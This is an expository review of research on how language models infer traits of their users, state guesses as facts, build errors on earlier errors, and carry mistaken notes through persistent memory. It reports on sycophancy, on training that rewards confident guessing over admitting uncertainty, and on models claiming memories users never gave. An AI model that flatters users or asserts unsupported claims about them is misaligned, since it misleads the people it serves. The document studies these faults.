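Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, controlled exactly what their simulated users revealed. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation began with an introduction and continued with six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In one round, a user might write "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food" and ask what else to try.

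Some users stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status in the introduction, while others only said hello. The topics were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group. For users who had stated a group, the stereotypical topics were those of a different group. For example, a man asked about clothing design. Neplenbroek and colleagues collected 404 stereotypical items, mostly from social science articles. Some of these items were real preferences of the group, so a model that treated them as weak evidence would not always have been wrong.

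The researchers used four methods to test which group the model inferred the user belonged to. They trained probes on the model's activations, and they measured which group it assigned the highest probability when completing a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is". They also asked direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests that required the same information, such as asking for a story about attending a festival from "my culture".

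The probes showed that stereotypical topics had a large effect when users had not stated their identity. For Gemma, the probe read "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of those about neutral topics. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. These percentages count how often "Asian" was the probe's top result, so they don't measure how strongly the model represented the user as Asian. The conversations also contained up to six stereotypical items, which is more evidence than a single cue such as Maya's.

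When asked directly about the user, every model named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, whichever group it was. When a model named no group, it usually replied that it had no access to personal data. But after a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama answered the request for a festival story with Korean street food and K-pop. An assistant's denial that it knows something about its user is therefore weak evidence that no guess about it affects the replies. However, the festival request more or less required the model to choose a culture, and it had little else to base the choice on.

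### Users whose statements the topics contradict

The models mostly retained a stated identity when the topics were neutral. Probe accuracy stayed above 90% for all four attributes in Llama, but fell to 67% for age in OLMo by the end of the conversation.

Users' stated identity had less influence on how the models represented them when the conversation covered topics stereotypically associated with another group. Even after users had stated their gender, Llama's probe predicted the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time. The effect was stronger in Gemma. For non-binary users, white users, and people with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Gemma also named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often when answering indirect questions.

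Maya's "for a year" also goes against what the neighbouring word suggests. The study didn't cover education, so it can't show how well a model would retain that detail. It does show that a model's activations can fit someone else better a few turns after it receives a plain statement about the user.

### How far the wording objection reaches

Garg's objection is much weaker against these results, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions such as "Hi, I'm an Asian man", which didn't include the foods or hobbies. A classifier trained on the text of the same introductions would have no basis for connecting miso soup with Asian people. That connection must have come from the language model, which had learned it from its own training text.

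The probe may still be detecting only a connection between words. The model could represent miso soup as an Asian food, and a probe for Asian users could pick that up even if the model had inferred nothing about who was eating it. The templates can't distinguish these explanations because the users in them talk only about their own tastes and traits. A better test would compare a user who loves miso soup with one who is cooking it for a neighbour. If the probe classified both users as Asian equally often, it would be detecting the food.

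The models' own predictions somewhat support the idea that the guess concerns the user. Stereotypical topics also affected which group the model assigned the highest probability when completing the sentence about the user's race, and that measure doesn't depend on a trained probe. But completing the sentence requires a guess, so the model may not have made one until then.

Another doubt is whether probes trained on introductions work on other kinds of text. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short messages with an added cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every possible answer counts equally, however rare. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on a mixture of real chats and prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Some of the drop may be because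 the right answer in the second test was whatever the model itself chose when asked multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on that mixture scored about 0.7 on it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues' templated conversations are much more like the short messages than real chats. Their readings may be sound for those conversations, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often a model misjudges users in ordinary use.

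Holmov and colleagues developed a method that depends less on invented cues. They put a conversation through a model and compressed the activations into 128 numbers. They then inserted those numbers into a copy of the model that hadn't been given the conversation, and adjusted the compression until the copy gave similar answers about attributes such as the user's income, political orientation and level of education (school or university).

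Steering with the compressed numbers changed 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the user, compared with 21% for the usual method of steering with the full activations and 13% for a random push of the same size. This is good evidence that a small set of numbers can represent much of what a model infers about its user. But steering one attribute also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the others. The method may be imprecise, or the model may link attributes to one another, as it would if it were inferring a type of person.

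The average of these compressed representations roughly indicates where a model's guesses start. In all three models tested, the average user came out as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though none of these readings had high confidence. The average also partly reflects the conversations in the sample, so it doesn't isolate the model's starting assumptions.

### Steering towards what the user said

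Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct their models by steering them. When stereotypical topics contradicted a user's introduction, they added the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations in ten of the later layers. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the model's most likely completion in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Answers to both direct and indirect questions also named it more often. But stronger steering eventually made the answers useless, reducing them to just the name of the group.

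Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the model towards "no information" for users who had stated nothing. This made the stereotyped group a less likely completion for some attributes, but it generally did not improve the answers to indirect questions, which named that group more often than before.

The training examples may explain this. The probes learned "no information" from greetings such as "Hello, can I ask you some questions?", so their weights may represent a conversation that has only just started rather than an instruction to ignore what miso soup suggests. Steering towards a stated group is easier because the introduction supplies a definite target. Maya's biography supplies one too, but somebody would have to build a probe that distinguishes a year of study from a degree.

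### Guesses about language and motives

Models also infer things about their users that don't fit demographic categories. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines a fault in early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The more closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals, the more information the description must have contained.

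The descriptions suggested that the model had taken slight and misleading cues as signs that the user's first language was Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. The model had learned a pattern that was present in this faulty data, where English messages often came with foreign-language replies.

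This evidence comes from a much larger and more capable model than the others in this line of research, but from only a handful of conversations. The descriptions also sometimes contain plainly false details, although their general themes tend to be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their account against the training data instead of relying on the descriptions alone.

Models also guess what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about people who had asked for personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. The researchers trained probes on the models' scores for assumptions like this one, then used them to steer the models. Changing the assumption changed how readily a model affirmed what the user had done.

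The name that researchers give to a direction is only a hypothesis about what it does. For example, Cheng and colleagues predicted that steering a model to treat the user as seeking objectivity would make it less flattering, but the model became more flattering.

One study found that people expect more objective information from an AI than from another person when they ask the same question. Models learn mostly from text people wrote to each other, so they may start with the wrong estimate of how many users want comfort.

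### An internal measure of expertise

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) is the study closest to Maya's case. Fuentes and Mueller looked for a direction in the activations that represents how competent the user is. They gave Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B sentences that an expert might write, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others that a beginner might write, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." They took the average difference in activations between the two sets as the expertise direction, as Geng and colleagues did for personality traits. A new message's expertise score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

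A test of the score used 2,000 work questions from 20 occupations, each with an added sentence giving the user's profession. For nearly all the occupations, the score was higher when the profession matched the question than when it came from an unrelated field. Wording alone can't explain this, because the sentences that defined the direction didn't mention any profession. However, the score could partly reflect how well the profession fits the question rather than what the model infers about the person.

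Steering along the direction changed the answers. A push towards expertise made them harder to read, with longer sentences and less common words, and a push the other way made them easier. The same direction also affected judgements about third parties. Fuentes and Mueller gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and asked whether to hire each candidate:

| Model | Hired when steered towards expertise | Hired without steering | Hired when steered away from expertise |
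|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Steering can't reveal everything about a model's normal behaviour. Steering Llama away from expertise cut its hiring rate by more than half, but without steering, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted. It seems to have relied more on other qualities, such as teamwork, even though steering along the expertise direction could override them.

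The scores also varied with details that don't indicate competence. For example, Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to users who called themselves white or Black than to those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian, although the reading level of its answers hardly varied by race. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's answers can miss biases in its activations. The evidence on race and gender is not entirely clear, because the paper's text describes differences but one caption reports no significant ones. The evidence for an effect of socioeconomic status is stronger, because that effect also appeared in the answers.

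All three models are small and at least two years old, and the prompts followed a few fixed patterns. The experiments also compare clear opposites: long study with a first attempt, a relevant profession with an irrelevant one, and a college graduate with someone who never attended. "Studied psychology for a year" lies between these extremes. The results give good reason to think that a model's activations would reflect something about Maya's competence, and that this could make its advice more technical even if the word "expertise" never appeared. They don't show whether her score would be closer to a psychologist's or a beginner's.

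## Why a guess is written down as a fact

Suppose a model's internal state amounts to a 60% guess that Maya is an expert in psychology. To match that guess, the model would write that she may be an expert, or not mention her expertise. If it instead writes "With your expertise in psychology...", Maya can't tell that it gave a 40% chance to her not being an expert. Most research on how this happens uses questions about general facts, so it applies only by analogy to claims about users and third parties.

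### One continuation out of many

Decoding is the step in which software picks a token using the model's probabilities. The simplest kind is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Suppose a model has written "With your" in a reply to Maya, and it gives "expertise" a 60% probability of coming next and "interest" 40%. Greedy decoding writes "expertise" every time. The usual alternative is sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that sampling often picks something other than the most likely word, so it is more than a softer form of greedy decoding. Here, it would write "expertise" in about 60% of replies and "interest" in the rest. But Maya sees only one reply, and whichever word it contains, it reads as a statement of fact.

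The model can write "expertise" even when that word's probability is below 50%. Suppose it gives "expertise" 34%, "interest" 26%, "studies" 20% and "year" 12%. The three modest words total 58%, but greedy decoding still picks "expertise" because the probability of a modest description is split among them.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found cases where a model answered wrongly because the probability of the right answer was split among several wordings. For a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model gave a total of about 50% to the opening tokens of the cathedral's various names, but no more than 24% to any one of them. It chose a wrong answer beginning with "Mos", which had 31%. Such cases made up only 3% to 10% of the wrong answers from the nine assistants they tested. In the larger assistants, the usual reason for a wrong answer was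 a single wrong word with a high probability, with little splitting.

Yeom and colleagues also report a much larger figure of 16% to 47% for wrong answers in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 20% when it began to write. Most of these answers started with a suitable token, as when the model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Because both names begin with "Adam", the probability of that token is weak evidence that the model was ever close to answering "Adam Smith".

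### Why the hedge is missing

A model can express doubt by writing "may" or "perhaps", but it assigns these words probabilities as it does any other word, and a 60% probability for "expertise" doesn't make "perhaps" likely. A hedge is even less likely after the opening "With your", because that phrase implies that Maya has whatever comes next. People who write "with your" to someone usually know that person, so hedges are probably rare at that point in the training text.

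In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi used short puzzles to test when a small model, Qwen3-4B, hedges. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and is not in the white one, so the right conclusion is that it *might* be in the blue box. The model wrongly expressed certainty on 14% of such puzzles when it completed a sentence about the object, 27% when the instructions allowed "I don't know", and 80% when they asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5.

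The researchers then looked for internal features (patterns in the activations) that pushed the model towards "is" or "might". When they suppressed the 20 features most responsible for "might", correct hedging fell from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 most responsible for "is" changed nothing. Strengthening the "might" features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. In this model, then, assertion was the default, and hedging depended on a small mechanism that sometimes failed to activate. This evidence is experimental, but it comes from one small model with its written reasoning switched off. The puzzles also asked directly about something uncertain, unlike a request for help with a notice.

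Even when a model hedges, the hedge is a poor guide to how confident the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the confidence of 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by asking each question several times and counting how often the answers contradicted one another. They then averaged this confidence across the sentences containing each hedge, and the averages differed little between hedges. The order of the averages was fairly stable from one set of questions to another, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the match between wording and confidence in leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 is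 perfect, and calls this only weak alignment.

### Errors that build on earlier errors

Once the word "expertise" is in the reply, it becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. In the earlier invented example, the word "psychology" implied a 17% chance that Maya was an expert and a 6% chance that the next sentence would mention patients. Suppose that the phrase "expertise in psychology" appears in half of the texts about experts, 1% of those about people who have studied some psychology, and 0.1% of the rest. If the model treats its own phrase as evidence, the chance that she is an expert rises to about 93%, and the chance that the next sentence mentions patients rises to 28%. The model is now much more likely to advise her on what to tell "your clients", even though Maya has given it no new information about herself.

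Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied such errors with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. In one set, the prompt listed twelve flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The answer was always no. GPT-4 often answered yes, then described a route that included a flight missing from the list. When the researchers asked about that flight in a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't exist. Across all three sets of questions, ChatGPT identified 67% of the false claims it had used to defend a wrong answer, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

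Both models had opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. Telling them to think step by step made them far more accurate, but when GPT-4 did get an answer wrong, it still supported it with claims of this sort about 95% of the time. In the flight questions, as in Maya's case, the prompt contained the correct information. The gap between the two conversations resembles the one in MirageBench, where models seemed more careful when asked directly what they could infer.

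Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, altered the first error to see what would follow, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. They used newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-27B. They took 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors by about as much, and when asked the question afresh, the models gave the right answer only twice in 111 attempts.

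The first claim therefore seems to influence what follows whether or not it is true. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers chose answers in which further claims followed the error, and almost any rewrite of them would probably have removed some of the later mistakes. The models also lacked the knowledge to do better, unlike an assistant that has been given Maya's biography.

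Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total over many turns, and made a chosen share of the totals in earlier turns wrong. They scored each turn on whether the model added correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically count as a new one. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion parameters. This result is strong evidence that errors in the context cause further errors, at least in arithmetic.

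Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning first were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why. Reasoning may help less when the error is in the same passage. Sadi and colleagues found that changing the first fact in Qwen3.6-27B's replies altered what came next, even though that model also reasons before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of a model becoming more confident in a wrong guess as it reasoned, going from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

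*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how errors cluster in longer factual answers. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Because difficult stretches of a topic could produce the same pattern, Chakrabarti also used a stronger model to adjust the word probabilities between one unsupported claim and the next. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, though some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's knowledge.

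On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B got worse faster than the smallest model over the course of an answer but was more accurate throughout. Its estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. Chakrabarti overstates this result by concluding that bigger models are less reliable.

### What post-training rewards

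Post-training appears to make models more confident when they begin an answer with the wrong word. Yeom and colleagues studied answers that began this way despite substantial support for the right word. In pretrained models of every size, the wrong word had an average probability of about 30%. In the assistants made from them, that probability rose with model size, from 31% to 57% in the Qwen models and from 33% to 49% in the Llama models. The comparison points to post-training as a whole but doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

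One possible reason is the way developers score answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) first prove that some errors are to be expected from pretraining, even if the training text contains none. They argue that a model can't reliably produce true statements if it can't tell them from false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

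Kalai and colleagues then ask why post-training doesn't teach models to say so. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and even a 1% guess earns more than an admission of ignorance. They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, then

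expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues proved that the incentive exists, but they did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. It is plausible that models optimised for such tests also guess more readily about people. However, no benchmark scores an assistant on whether it described Maya correctly in passing, so the habit of guessing would have to carry over from exam questions to ordinary replies.

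A second candidate is human taste. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised version of the training, each reply's probability changes according to

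new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Any trait that tends to go with a high reward becomes more common. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies to people like Maya flatter them, and that a flattering reply always scores one point more than a plain one. With β at 1, the share of flattering replies rises to 54%, and with β at 2, to 76%. A small preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the assistant. If the original model never flattered anyone, the training would have nothing to amplify.

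Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and, for each, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the selected answer more sycophantic on questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less sycophantic on the rest.

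This experiment supports the mechanism, because increasing the pressure moved behaviour in the direction the scores predicted. But the evidence covers only agreement with something the user has said, and Maya never called herself an expert. The same mathematics would apply if raters preferred replies that sounded specific, fluent or complimentary about the user. A rater comparing two replies to Maya might well prefer the one that mentions her expertise, and might not check that claim against her biography. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure that preference, however, so its role in over-inference is a guess.

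### Requests that call for invention

Writers are expected to include certain details in some documents, such as achievements in a letter of recommendation or hopes in a dating profile. The letters in MirageBench contained claims such as "demonstrated exceptional leadership" and "mentored junior colleagues" about people who had mentioned little more than a job and a hobby. Sun and colleagues attribute these claims to the conventions of the genre, partly because fabrications in the letters far outnumbered stereotypes. The mentoring claim, for example, comes from the standard form of a reference rather than from a belief about software engineers.

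That explanation is plausible, but the requests being compared differed in several ways at once. Letters are usually longer than gift suggestions, for instance, and Sun and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.59 between the length of replies and how often models reported over-inference in their own work. To separate genre from length, a study would need to compare letters and gift suggestions of the same length, based on the same facts. Takano's résumé experiment, in which the model described candidates as meeting job requirements that they didn't meet, comes closer to isolating the demands of a document.

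Whether an invented detail is an error depends on what the user wanted. Kalai and colleagues exempt fiction from their account of what post-training should prevent. If Maya asked for a story about a baker who could read her customers' minds, she would expect the model to make things up, but if she asked what her biography says about her education, any addition would be a mistake. A letter of recommendation is harder to classify because a model can write it like a story, by supplying the usual events, but an employer will read it as information about a real person. Invented hopes in a dating profile are less risky as long as Maya reads the draft, because she knows whether they are hers.

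Genre is a weaker explanation for the phrase "With your expertise in psychology..." in a reply about a shop notice. The notice has no place for its author's qualifications, and the phrase comes before it, in the assistant's message to Maya. Personal advice may have its own convention of opening with a flattering remark about the reader's background. Researchers could test this by asking for the same notice with and without an introductory message and counting the claims about Maya in each.

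## How memory turns a passing mention into a lasting trait

If an assistant calls Maya an expert in a reply about a shop notice, the mistake normally ends with the conversation. The next time she pastes in her biography, the model reads all fourteen words again and may describe her correctly. Persistent memory can preserve the mistake by storing notes about a user and adding them to the model's input in later conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a version of it. If one of the notes calls Maya an expert, every new conversation starts with that mistake in the model's input.

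Most of the evidence concerns users, but a few experiments test how stored notes affect judgements about other people.

### Five steps from remark to reply

This table follows Maya's remark through a typical memory system. The wording at each step is invented.

| Step | What happens | What remains of the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A model picks out details that may be useful later | "Studied psychology for a year" |
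| Compression | A model shortens the note or merges it with others | "Background in psychology" |
| Storage | Software saves the note, often without the original message | "Background in psychology" |
| Retrieval | Software selects notes for a new conversation | "Background in psychology" |
| Reinsertion | Software adds the notes to the input, and the model replies | "As an expert in psychology, you..." |

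Researchers have observed losses like these during extraction and compression, and have often seen models misuse notes after reinserting them. The evidence for the last change, from "background" to "expert", is only indirect.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *PersistBench* that ChatGPT may save notes after any message, while Claude saves them at the end of a session. They also report that such assistants usually add a fixed set of notes to every conversation instead of searching for relevant ones. Maya's year of psychology would then be in the input even if she asked about flour.

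### What gets saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes ChatGPT saved from real conversations. Eighty people, mostly from the United States and Europe, donated their ChatGPT histories, and 65 had saved notes, 2,050 in all. For 96% of the notes, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. They used GPT-4o to classify the notes, and it found psychological content in 52%, such as a person's feelings, wishes or beliefs.

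Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the notes to be directly grounded in what the user had said. In MirageBench, only about a quarter of claims were grounded, though saving a note requires much less invention than writing a letter of recommendation. The 65 people averaged about 32 notes each, so around five per person lacked direct support. Some of these may have been reasonable inferences, but a note like "background in psychology" might well pass as grounded because the conversation did mention psychology.

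A smaller study suggests that faulty notes more often add something than leave something out. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) identified 29 bad notes in a hand-labelled collection, and 27 contained details the model had made up or inferred. The rest of the paper is about notes that keep a claim but lose its hedge or source. When Kwon gave eight hedged remarks to Mem0, a widely used memory product, an automatic checker flagged five of the resulting notes. That count is rough, because the sample is very small and about a quarter of the checker's flags on real notes are false alarms.

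### What a shorter note can no longer show

Compression has a cost that no system can avoid. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) describes it with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If X is the original text, Z is the compressed note and A is the answer to some later question, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A note can't reveal more about Maya than the text it came from. The system also has to decide what to drop before anyone knows what she will ask, and details that seemed minor at the time, such as dates and negations, may turn out to matter.

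In the invented figures for Maya's biography, her full clause left a 1% chance that she was an expert. But the note "background in psychology" could be short for that clause or for "has a doctorate in psychology". A reader who has only the note can't tell which, and should go back to 17%, the figure for the word "psychology" alone. Even a model that reasoned perfectly would therefore be more likely to misjudge her.

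*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries keep broad patterns and lose exceptions and fine distinctions first. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, measured a similar loss by having Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words. One of the notes made a claim with a qualifier in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)". Across 60 claims, the model kept the qualifier 21% of the time, presented the claim as plain fact 28% of the time, and dropped the claim altogether the rest of the time. In an earlier version with a single short note and plenty of room, nothing was lost, so the loss depends on how much the model has to compress. These qualifiers expressed certainty rather than duration, so the result is only an analogy for losing a phrase like "for a year".

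Models then tend to take the wording of a note at face value. In Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), five models decided whether to grant an employee's requests for access to a computer system. When the input falsely stated that the employee's clearance was "admin", all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it stated that the employee was "probably" an admin, two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. A note that says "background in psychology" has likewise lost the words that would have made a model cautious. However, the experiment doesn't show a model treating a background as expertise, and its scenarios were few and artificial.

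### Notes that outlive the facts

A note can also become false after the system saves it. Kwon gave Mem0 and another memory product, LangMem, conversations that mentioned Alice's promotion to admin, a role she later lost. When the conversation included the loss of the role, both products updated the note, and the model wrongly granted none of her 16 requests. When she lost the role outside the conversation, both kept the old note, and the model wrongly granted 11 requests with one product and 12 with the other. Maya's assistant would make the same kind of mistake if she sold the bakery without mentioning it.

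*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) points out that a summary that keeps a conclusion but not its basis preserves any mistake in it and removes the means of correcting it. ChatGPT's users can read, edit and delete their notes, so Maya could restore "for a year" herself, but she would first have to notice that it was missing. She also can't rely on an assistant to revise its notes unprompted. In MirageBench's small pilot, models never withdrew an inference after a later remark contradicted it.

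### Keeping the misconception and losing the correction

Extraction can also separate what a user said from the reply it received. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, took 598 questions on science, medicine and morals from existing tests. For each one, they had two models write a conversation in which a user expressed a plausible misconception to an assistant. They then put the original question to a model, with the whole conversation, with notes from one of three memory products, or with nothing. Their main measure was how often the model abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one that the misconception favoured. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

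| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The effect was small on science and medicine but very large on moral questions, even though Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens. One reason is that Mem0 mostly recorded the user's side. Its results on moral questions were similar whether the assistant argued against the user (42.1%) or supported them (43.7%), but fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

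When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of roughly similar length that covered both speakers, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, so shortening the conversation was not enough to cause the problem. Averaged over their tests, the rate on moral questions was also higher when notes were introduced as memories (31.2%) than when the same notes were laid out as a chat (20.0%).

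If a user still held a misconception, a note recording that belief was accurate. The model went wrong by treating the user's belief as evidence about the correct answer.

### False notes and misplaced true ones

Research on memory often discusses two faults together: storing something false about a person, and using something true where it has no bearing. Maya could meet either of them, or both at once:

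| Stored note | She asks for a psychology book | She asks how to treat a bee sting |
|---|---|---|
| "Studied psychology for a year" | The assistant suggests a second-year textbook, which is useful | The assistant brings up her psychology course, which is irrelevant |
| "Expert in psychology" | The assistant suggests a specialist monograph, which is too advanced | The assistant praises her expertise, which is false and irrelevant |

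Irrelevant notes and false notes need different remedies. Filtering out irrelevant notes would improve the answers about the bee sting, but the false note would still get through when she asked for a book, where it would mislead her most. Making the notes accurate would fix the book suggestion, but the advice about stings would still contain the odd reference to her course.

PersistBench, OP-Bench and RPEval, three benchmarks from early 2026, mainly test how models use notes. High failure rates on them are therefore not evidence that memory systems store false traits.

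### Notes that leak into other areas of life

PersistBench has 500 tests, each with a request and 4 to 16 notes about an invented user. In 200 of them, the notes come from areas of life unrelated to the request. In another 200, the notes contain beliefs or traits that could lead a model to agree with the user, and in the remaining 100, the notes are needed for a good answer. Pulipaka and colleagues ran the tests on 18 models and had another model judge the replies.

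Irrelevant notes affected the answers of half of the models in at least 53% of the tests for this problem. The rate was 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. The worst combination was notes about education and formative experiences in answers about health, at 61%. A note that Maya studied psychology for a year is of this kind, and it could easily come up if she asked about poor sleep. Models also applied users' traits to other people in 45.1% of tests that described someone in a parallel situation.

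The percentages are much higher than an ordinary user should expect. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of notes and requests that made models fail. They generated three replies per test and counted the test as a failure if any reply was bad. If the three replies failed independently, a 53% failure rate would mean each had about a 22% chance of failing. Some tests are harder than others, so the true average for single replies lies between 22% and 53%. But when the researchers shuffled the notes between tests as a control, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer, which shows that the notes were responsible.

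Models failed even more often by agreeing with the user. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and GPT-5.2, the best model, failed 59% of the time. Switching memory off reduced these failures substantially. In one group of tests, the notes presented the user as an expert and the models deferred to that expertise, with an average failure rate of 92.0%. If Maya's notes falsely described her as an "expert in psychology", the assistant might accept a mistaken claim about psychology that it would otherwise have corrected.

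### When personal details crowd out the question

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, divide over-personalization into three kinds:

- *Irrelevance* is bringing in personal details that the question doesn't call for. In one example, a software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew.
- *Sycophancy* is siding with the user at the expense of accuracy, which includes claiming to remember things the user never said.
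- *Repetition* is giving nearly the same answer to different questions because the same notes keep coming up.

They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users, based on long conversations from an existing dataset, and tested six models with five memory methods each. In all 30 combinations, the model scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than it did without memory. The more elaborate memory systems generally did worse. GPT-4o mini, for instance, scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory, 56.0 with simple retrieval of past text, and 40.5 with the more elaborate MemU, which summarises its notes.

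Some of this drop was inevitable, because a model with no notes can't mention them. That is why GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 on wholly irrelevant questions before it had memory. Annotators also made failure likely by keeping only questions where the reply with memory seemed inappropriate compared with the reply without it. OP-Bench is therefore more useful for comparing memory systems than for estimating how often users receive inappropriate replies.

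To find out why the replies went wrong, Hu and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. After adjusting for length, they found that models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question. The memory systems contributed to the problem by returning notes even when none were relevant. The attention result is consistent with the notes crowding out the question, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a token can receive high attention without determining the answer.

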